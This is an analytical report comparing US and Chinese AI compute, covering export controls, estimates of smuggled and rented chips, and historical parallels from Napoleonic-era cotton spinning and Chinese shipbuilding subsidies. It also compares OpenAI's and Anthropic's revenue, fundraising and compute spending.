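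Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used the Napoleonic Wars to test whether shelter from this competition would help. Napoleon closed the ports under his control to British goods, but he could not close southern Europe, where the British navy was strong and Spain was in revolt. British merchants smuggled their yarn in through Gibraltar and Malta. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France, but access changed little in the south. Juhász reconstructed the routes from a shipping newspaper and found that the average French region's distance from London, measured as the equivalent journey over land, rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055.

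She then compared spinning capacity in 1803 and 1812 across regions that the blockade had cut off to different degrees. Capacity grew more in regions with more protection. The difference in growth between a region at the 75th percentile of protection and one at the 25th was about as large as the average region's total capacity at the end of the blockade. She checked the result against wool spinning and leather tanning, which should not have responded in the same way.

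The advantage lasted long after the war. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade meant about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. A jenny wore out in about ten years, so owners must have kept investing in the same places. Firms were also more productive in 1840 where there was more spinning nearby, which is consistent with firms learning from each other, as in the model by Brezis and colleagues. The published version (Juhász 2018) reports that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the century, but not later.

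Whether the blockade helped France catch up with Britain is less clear. Juhász compares French regions with each other, and spinning in some southern regions shrank while the north grew, so part of the north's gain could have come at the south's expense. France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods after 1815. Juhász points out that French cotton exports rose after the war, even relative to British ones, which is hard to achieve with tariffs alone. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the economic-history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016) replies that the French industry was still strikingly backward around 1860, partly because of the continued protection. They could both be right, since an industry can export successfully and still be far behind the leader.

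US controls on chip exports put Chinese chipmakers in roughly the position of the northern French spinners by keeping the best foreign chips out of their home market. Swedish computer engineers were in a similar position after 1948 and did well, at least for a time. If the parallel holds, the controls will slow Chinese AI developers now but later give them a stronger domestic supplier, which might survive after the controls end.

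ASML's lithography machines would be far harder to copy than a spinning jenny, which cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and which French workshops could build from drawings with some help from people who had used one. The blockade also protected French spinners from competing British goods without changing their access to British machines. The restriction on lithography machines is more like Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines. That ban applied to every French region before, during and after the blockade, so Juhász's comparison can't measure its effect. Her results are more relevant to chip design and older manufacturing methods, where Chinese companies already have equipment and can learn by using it.

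Protection also burdens the industries that buy from the protected producers. French weavers had to buy more expensive yarn while the spinners learned, and AI model developers have to make do with worse chips. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász was cautious about applying her findings today. She noted that companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily, which might let a follower reach the frontier faster. She also thought the argument for protecting young industries only really worked for countries not yet at the frontier, so it gives the United States little reason to shelter its own producers.

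### What it cost to buy a lead in ships

French spinners were protected by a war, whereas China's rise to first place in shipbuilding was due in part to deliberate subsidies. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, estimated how much the subsidies contributed after the government made shipbuilding a priority in 2006. The government did not publish most of its subsidies, so they inferred them from how far Chinese shipyards' costs fell below the level suggested by the yards' earlier record and by foreign competitors. They then simulated the world market without the subsidies.

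This is weaker evidence than a natural experiment, because the method would count an unrelated improvement in Chinese yards as a subsidy. The economists concluded that state support raised China's share of the world market by more than 40% between 2006 and 2013, largely at the expense of Japan and South Korea. The support cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than Chinese shipbuilders gained in profit. Much of the waste came from paying new firms to enter the industry, which attracted small, inefficient yards and left much capacity idle when demand fell. Subsidies for production and investment were more effective, and the money would have achieved more if the government had spent more of it during the slump and on the more efficient yards.

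A government that cares more about market share than returns can therefore gain ground within a few years, and several governments might take that view of AI. They could pay for data centres or cover a domestic chipmaker's losses, just as China paid for shipyards. Money was enough for the Chinese yards because they could buy steel, engines and designs on an open market. But a government can't buy a lithography machine that the maker isn't allowed to sell, so more of its subsidy is likely to go on buying older machines and covering lower yields and higher prices.

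## Chip sales and customs data: national shares of AI compute

China can subsidise data centres as it did shipyards, but it can't legally buy ASML's best machines or Nvidia's best chips. Its total computing power should show how far these restrictions have set it back. No government publishes that figure, so researchers estimate it from records that companies and customs offices keep for other reasons.

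### How researchers locate the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production figures. In principle, the number of chips a country gains equals its imports plus its domestic production, minus its exports. But customs offices mainly record the value of goods, so converting their figures into computing power requires assumptions about which chips were bought.

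Trade statistics also have large gaps. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, official imports and domestic production account for only half of the chips the United States uses. The rest presumably arrive inside other goods. AI chips often cross borders inside servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that the standard trade codes do not separate an AI server from a cheap laptop.

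Chipmakers' accounts are a better guide to the world total, but not to where the chips go. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the big American cloud companies, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. This method estimates who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them.

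Satellite images and building permits show where chips are, but only at sites somebody has found. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. China is especially hard to observe. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of a chart of planned clusters because little is known about its plans.

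### The American share has been rising

Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The lead ratio of 7.2 comes from these estimates, which Epoch AI published in October 2026.

Epoch AI's summary gives only the totals, but Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, breaks them down by year. It reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. These second-hand figures are consistent with Epoch AI's total. Vendors had sold roughly 7 million H100-equivalents before 2025 and sold another 13 million that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they sold about 13 million more in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these amounts gives an American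 share of 72%.

The American share of additions therefore rose by about a quarter between 2022–24 and early 2026. Unless China's share rose by more than that, the lead ratio in additions also rose. American buyers now take 78% of additions, compared with 72% of all compute supplied so far, so the American share of the stock should keep rising as long as they take that much.

China received 18% of the chips by number, according to Banyan Hill, but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip sent to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere. Export controls are one reason for the difference.

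### What the controls restrict

The United States began by restricting sales to particular companies and sales of chipmaking machines. In 2019 it put Huawei on a list of businesses that American companies need a licence to supply. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of all chips above certain performance levels, and a year later tightened the limits. Nvidia responded by designing a slower chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, but they amounted to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

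In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, and China could then have bought more American chips than it did. But by then the Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China for the quarter, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes.

A larger change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, agreed to consider applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, and AMD's comparable MI325X. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation also put a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Exporters must show that their sales to China will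 not leave American customers short. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that BIS gave no method for judging this.

The rule also caps the volume of sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would provide about three-quarters as much compute as China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025.

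It is unclear how many H200s have reached China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing can approve imports selectively. American officials also have difficulty checking who uses the chips once they arrive. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

The limits on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run, because they determine what China can make itself. ASML still sells China some of its older models and expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there. Heffernan's commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, which collects figures from several research groups, cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, work properly. The share at TSMC is 90%, so SMIC must process about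 three and a half times as much silicon for each working chip.

High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei. Largely as a result, Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

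To estimate how many chips are diverted, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had found at its sites. Most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court. Epoch AI discounted the total for error, then scaled it up on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light.

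That assumption is largely a guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the estimate based on diversion and 700,000 for the one based on dealers. Blending the two gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

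Blending the two estimates also narrowed the range. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. Earlier estimates offer little independent support because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its figure of 452,000 partly on work by CNAS, which Epoch AI also used.

Trade data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or over a quarter of the central estimate. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that the true number of diverted chips is almost certainly higher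 than the number it found.

The size of the American lead depends considerably on how many chips were smuggled into China. By the end of 2025, China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Including smuggled chips raises its share to 9% on the central estimate, with a range of 7% to 14%. The yearly figures imply that the United States had about 68%, so the American lead ratio could have been anywhere from 5 to 9. If both countries tripled their stocks every year, the lags at the two ends of that range would differ by about seven months.

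Smuggling does not seem to have shrunk the lead, however. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, about as fast as the world's stock of compute grew.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) relayed this story from the *Wall Street Journal*.

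Renting has since become a large business. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting provided about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies in November 2026. According to the Russian site ServerNews, an Institute for Progress study gives almost the same share, with 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents rented. But ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and it fell mainly because ChinaTalk had built a new model.

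Rented chips are more useful to Chinese developers than this proportion suggests. They come in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, across the strait from Singapore.

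The United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is American. It ends a form of self-certification that had let manufacturers ship advanced chips to Chinese designers.

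ChinaTalk calculates that by the end of 2028, blocking an extra 10 percentage points of China's rented compute would have delayed its frontier compute by a little over a month. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of all renting. That might be optimistic because compute used only for recommendation systems is exempt, and one company, probably ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest Johor sites. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of that business could continue.

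Export controls do not cover data centres inside the United States either, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the controls to some of these rentals. Until then, chips rented this way will count towards the American share even though Chinese companies are using them.

BIS has been stricter about chips that Chinese companies would own abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute China has overseas. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

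### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of what Chinese companies can build with their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, in August 2026 it drew 170 megawatts and had 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI worked this out from satellite images. Its researchers counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They checked the power figure against the size of the electrical substation and of the backup generators. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were there. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the estimate as about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older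 910B.

Horinger has grown quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but the relative lead of the world's largest site has barely changed. The largest site in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger was 6% of its size, and Horinger is now 7% of the size of the largest site. The lag is about two years. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents.

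Huawei's next two buildings should bring Horinger to 104,000 around the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. If the world record keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold by early 2028, and Horinger will fall to around 2% of it. But this ratio compares one company's campus with whichever site is largest, so it can jump when a single building opens. It also leaves out other campuses, including one Huawei is planning at Wuhu that should be slightly larger than Horinger.

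### Why estimates of China's share differ

Estimates of China's share of AI compute include 6%, 9%, 10% and 15%, depending on what the researcher counted. The highest is from May 2025, when Epoch AI listed the world's known clusters and found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China.

The figure the Federal Reserve treats as a lower bound can be the highest because the list missed American clusters as well as Chinese ones, so a lower bound on China's compute isn't a lower bound on its share. The list is also older than the other estimates. Most of the world's present AI compute has come into use since then, and over 70% of that new compute went to the United States.

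The 10% in the customs data is close to the 9% from adding smuggled chips to legal purchases and domestic production, probably because the customs data already include some of the smuggled chips. Smuggling servers into China breaks American law, but selling them there is legal, and Chinese customs officers evidently record some servers that the exporting country does not, as in the Malaysian case. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 to the customs figure would therefore probably count some chips twice.

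ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a different method and reached a higher figure. It added up all legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of what vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, a colleague working separately estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems and model training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He assumed that only 20% of the country's chips were working at any moment, which gave the same total.

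The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The author considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give anything from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He also said that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

The countries look much closer when compared by data-centre power capacity. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives China 24 gigawatts of working capacity and the United States 56, a ratio of only 2.3. These totals include data centres not used for AI. SemiAnalysis also considers Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, so if all of this capacity ran each country's own AI chips, the United States would have nearly 6 times China's computing power.

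| Measure | United States | China | What it leaves out | Is the US lead eroding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied since 2022, from customs data | 72% | about 10% | Chips rented abroad | No, the US share is rising |
| Legal purchases and domestic production, end of 2025 | about 68% | about 6% | Smuggled and rented chips | Probably not |
| The same with smuggled chips | about 68% | about 9% (7% to 14%) | Rented chips | No clear sign |
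| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Undiscovered clusters | Unknown, as it is a single date |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, by compute | 14 | 1 | All other sites | Hardly changed since mid-2025 |
| Data-centre power | 56 GW | 24 GW | What the computers do | It could |

The lead looks least secure in power. Chinese companies are building or have announced another 50 gigawatts, twice what they have now. They can finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, and electricity in parts of Inner Mongolia costs less than half as much as in Beijing. But data centres also need chips, so if the controls on chips hold, China could close much of the gap in power and still fall further behind in compute.

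### Whether rated performance misleads

All the shares in H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a measure that fits the H20 poorly. The H20's rated speed is about 15% of an H100's, but it has plenty of fast memory, and the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* put it 20% ahead of the H100 at running trained models.

China's H20s are usually counted as 220,000 H100-equivalents, at 0.15 H100s per chip, which implies about 1.5 million chips. Counting each chip as 1.2 H100s instead would make them equivalent to nearly 1.8 million H100s and raise China's total at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, from about 1.9 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. The usual count greatly understates how useful the H20s were to companies that mostly need to serve existing models.

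Applying the same standard to every country's chips probably favours the United States, though. Epoch AI's newer index of agentic work takes memory into account, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Nvidia's Blackwell chips make up half of the world's compute by rated speed but about 73% by this index, and Google's latest TPUs make up another 14%. The remaining 13% covers all other chips, including every H100 and H200 in the West, the H20s and Huawei's chips. China's share has to fit within that 13%, except for the Blackwells that Chinese companies have smuggled or rented.

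The index is only a calculation. When Epoch AI tested it on a real model, one of the newest Blackwell chips produced about half the predicted output. This casts doubt on the exact percentages, but Blackwell's advantage is so large that it would probably remain even with a similar error.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* criticises chip-by-chip comparison on different grounds. It describes how Huawei connects 384 of its 910C chips so that they work as a single system. Each chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but Huawei's system uses five times as many chips as Nvidia's and outperforms it by a wide margin.

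Huawei's design changes the national total little, because H100-equivalents already add up the performance of every chip, however engineers connect them. The design makes up for weak chips by using more of them and more electricity, but China is short of chips. The 105,000 chips at Horinger would fill only about 270 such systems.

Official ratings tend to overstate China's compute because of problems with the software for its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Chinese hardware is catching up in its specifications, but describes its software as unstable and badly documented. Developers who have to spend weeks working around these faults get less out of each H100-equivalent than developers using Nvidia chips.

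### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitution

The history of French cotton suggests a more serious objection, which is that the controls protect the American lead now while creating the rival that will end it. The controls shelter Chinese chipmakers from American competition, and the Chinese government is adding to that protection. Regulators have told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Other data centres that choose Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water.

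There are signs that this is working. Horinger runs on Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has begun small-scale production of an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. As early as 2025, a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions.

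The quantities of Chinese chips are still small. If Meituan's chips were all 910Cs, which Huawei rates at about 76% of an H100, its cluster would be equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 2. The American share of new compute has also kept rising, which should not have happened if Chinese chips were already replacing the ones that the controls keep out.

The United States may not be able to slow China's shift to domestic chips by selling it more American ones. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted the imports. The export controls may have convinced the Chinese government that it needed its own supply, and it is unlikely to give up that effort just because American policy has become friendlier.

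Selling China more chips would also affect the lead much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The export controls would be counterproductive only if they strengthened Chinese chipmakers enough to add more compute than the controls keep out in the meantime. That has not happened yet, but it could in the 2030s, especially if Chinese companies learn to make their own memory and lithography machines.

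## Financial records: how capital and compute shift between countries and companies

Export controls limit which chips China can buy, but every developer is also limited by how much money it can raise or earn. Money is easier to trace than chips because companies announce their funding rounds and listed companies have to publish accounts.

### Private investment in the United States and China

American AI companies raised $285.9 billion from private investors in 2025 and Chinese ones raised $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a lead ratio of 23. American investment had grown by 160% in a year and Chinese investment by 32%, so the ratio in 2024 must have been just under 12. For 2013 to 2024 combined, it was about 4.

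Most of the money went into a small number of very large deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times the Chinese total, but the US-to-China ratio would still have been about 20 without it.

These figures leave out the Chinese state's investments through government guidance funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than Chinese AI companies raised from private investors between 2013 and 2025, so private investment is a poor measure of China's total effort. But counting state money probably would not close the gap in 2025. Early that year, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Even if the fund had spent everything on AI within the year, American companies would still have raised nearly twice as much as Chinese companies.

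### What the large companies spend and earn

Private investment figures also leave out companies that pay for data centres from their own profits, and these companies buy most of the chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Some of this money goes on warehouses and ordinary servers.

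Chinese spending is harder to add up, partly because ByteDance is private and doesn't publish full accounts. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. If ByteDance and Tencent each spent as much, the three would together spend $53 billion a year, and the four American companies would have outspent them by nearly 8 to 1 in 2025. This is a rough guess, but it is much closer to the compute ratio of 7.2 than the private investment ratio of 23 is.

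The gap in revenue is somewhat wider. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. AI also helps the Chinese firms sell advertising and cloud services, and this indirect income from AI is hard to separate from the rest of their business.

Chinese companies earn so little from AI itself that they have to pay for much of their compute with profits from shopping, games and advertising. Japanese chipmakers took the lead in memory with similar support from their parent companies, so this need not be a fatal weakness. But it makes Chinese spending on AI depend on how long the owners will wait for a return.

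### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

The lead among American developers has been much less stable than the lead between countries. Until recently, most figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were run rates, which usually multiply one month's sales by twelve. OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic's reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, after growing roughly tenfold in a year. OpenAI's lead ratio over Anthropic therefore fell from about 6 to 2.2 during 2025.

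Anthropic's run rate then rose to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, mainly because companies were paying for its models to write software and carry out other long tasks. It was $47 billion by late May. OpenAI was growing too, but Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, at about the time Epoch AI had projected in an early extrapolation.

Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which it filed in October 2026 and amended in November. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*. OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but its audited results for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue for that year at $13.07 billion and notes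 that the *Financial Times* had verified the leak.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025, run rate | $6 billion | about $1 billion | 6 |
| Whole of 2025, revenue | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.9 |
| End of 2025, run rate | $20 billion | $9 billion | 2.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026, revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 0.58 |
| Third quarter of 2026, revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 0.59 |

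OpenAI's 6-to-1 revenue lead over Anthropic disappeared in about a year and a half, although OpenAI's sales had grown several-fold. In the Japanese industries Sutton studied, only about one leader in five lost first place to the runner-up within five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are a single case that attracted attention because it was so dramatic, but it shows that a large revenue lead gives little protection when the follower is growing three times as fast.

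OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, so the ratio between the two companies' revenues hardly changed, but the absolute gap widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

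The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI looks smaller in the monthly figures. According to Reuters, Anthropic's run rate crossed $65 billion in July, which would mean sales of about $5.4 billion that month. It then needed an average of only about $5.8 billion a month in August and September to reach $17 billion for the quarter, so most of its growth between the two quarters had happened by July. OpenAI's September run rate of almost $50 billion implies sales of about $4.1 billion that month, nearly 25% more than its monthly average for the quarter. On these estimates, Anthropic's sales were about 1.4 times OpenAI's in September, compared with 1.7 times over the quarter as a whole.

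### Two ways of counting revenue

In late September, Mills of Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion (*Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). OpenAI had apparently given investors both figures. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher figure was mainly an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does.

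The difference concerns sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's fee as a cost. Reuters calculated that such fees average about 16%, so a company that counted only what it kept would record $84. About half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud partners. If that was still true in 2026, deducting the fees would reduce its revenue by about 8% and its third-quarter lead from 1.7 times to about 1.6 times.

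Adjusting OpenAI's figure instead changes the result far more. Counting its partners' sales raises its September run rate by about 40%, which would roughly match Anthropic's. The two adjustments should be closer in size if they measure the same thing. The $70 billion probably includes sales of which OpenAI receives only a small part. Outsiders can't check this until OpenAI publishes accounts, and it has put off a listing until at least 2027.

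In this case, unnamed sources were more reliable about quarterly revenue than about run rates. Press reports had put Anthropic's revenue at $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion for the third, and the figures from its filings are $4.7 billion and $17.0 billion. A run rate is less definite than a quarter's accounted revenue because it depends on which month a company picks and whose sales it counts.

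Forecasts based on run rates have also been changing quickly. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, but investors have since lowered their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. OpenAI expects $70 billion by then, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. If both forecasts are right, the two companies will end the year almost level.

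Some of Anthropic's sales may also help its rivals, because other developers pay to use its models and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit this, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amended prospectus doesn't disclose how much revenue is at stake. If Anthropic succeeds, it could lose sales now but keep its technical lead longer.

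### From revenue to funding to compute

A developer with fast-growing sales can raise money from investors who expect the growth to continue. It spends the money on compute, which it uses to serve more customers and train better models, and so earns more. A lead in revenue can become a lead in compute this way over time.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Its cash and short-term investments grew from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $132 billion in June. Its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, about $79 billion for the company and the rest for its founders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Its spending on compute rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third.

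OpenAI nevertheless still seems to be buying more compute than Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. OpenAI's compute spending would then have gone from 2.4 times Anthropic's in 2025 to about 1.7 times, while Anthropic overtook it in revenue by a wide margin. Compute lags revenue because companies sign contracts for it years ahead and data centres take time to build.

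OpenAI can outspend a rival that earns more because investors make up the difference. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, so customers covered less than half of its costs. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million. Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares became more valuable.

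### Where the loop breaks

Anthropic has recently been limited more by chips than by money. It began the third quarter with more than $130 billion in hand, but bought $5 billion worth of compute on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. Asianet Newsable reports that this was a primary reason for its operating loss that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Other buyers faced the same shortage, and Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026.

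A developer can avoid such prices by signing long contracts, but then it has to pay even if its customers leave. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, though some of the commitments run until 2045. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay about $250 billion no matter how much compute it uses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

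Anthropic's customers are less tied to it than it is to its suppliers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If sales had been a fifth lower in the third quarter and costs the same, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to bear losses of that size for many years. But its commitments are growing, and if sales fell, investors might value the company at much less. That would make it harder to raise more money and could reverse the loop that helped Anthropic catch up.

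Suppliers can also pull out of some contracts. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus data centres, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SpaceX develops competing models, so it might want the chips back if its own business picked up. Amazon and Google have more reason to keep supplying Anthropic because they own large stakes in it, and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the November offering. But if demand for AI fell, suppliers who are also shareholders would lose money on their investments as well as sales.

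Developers and their suppliers also increasingly rely on debt. SpaceX has arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion to lease chips to Anthropic. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt trades at a yield of around 8.5%.

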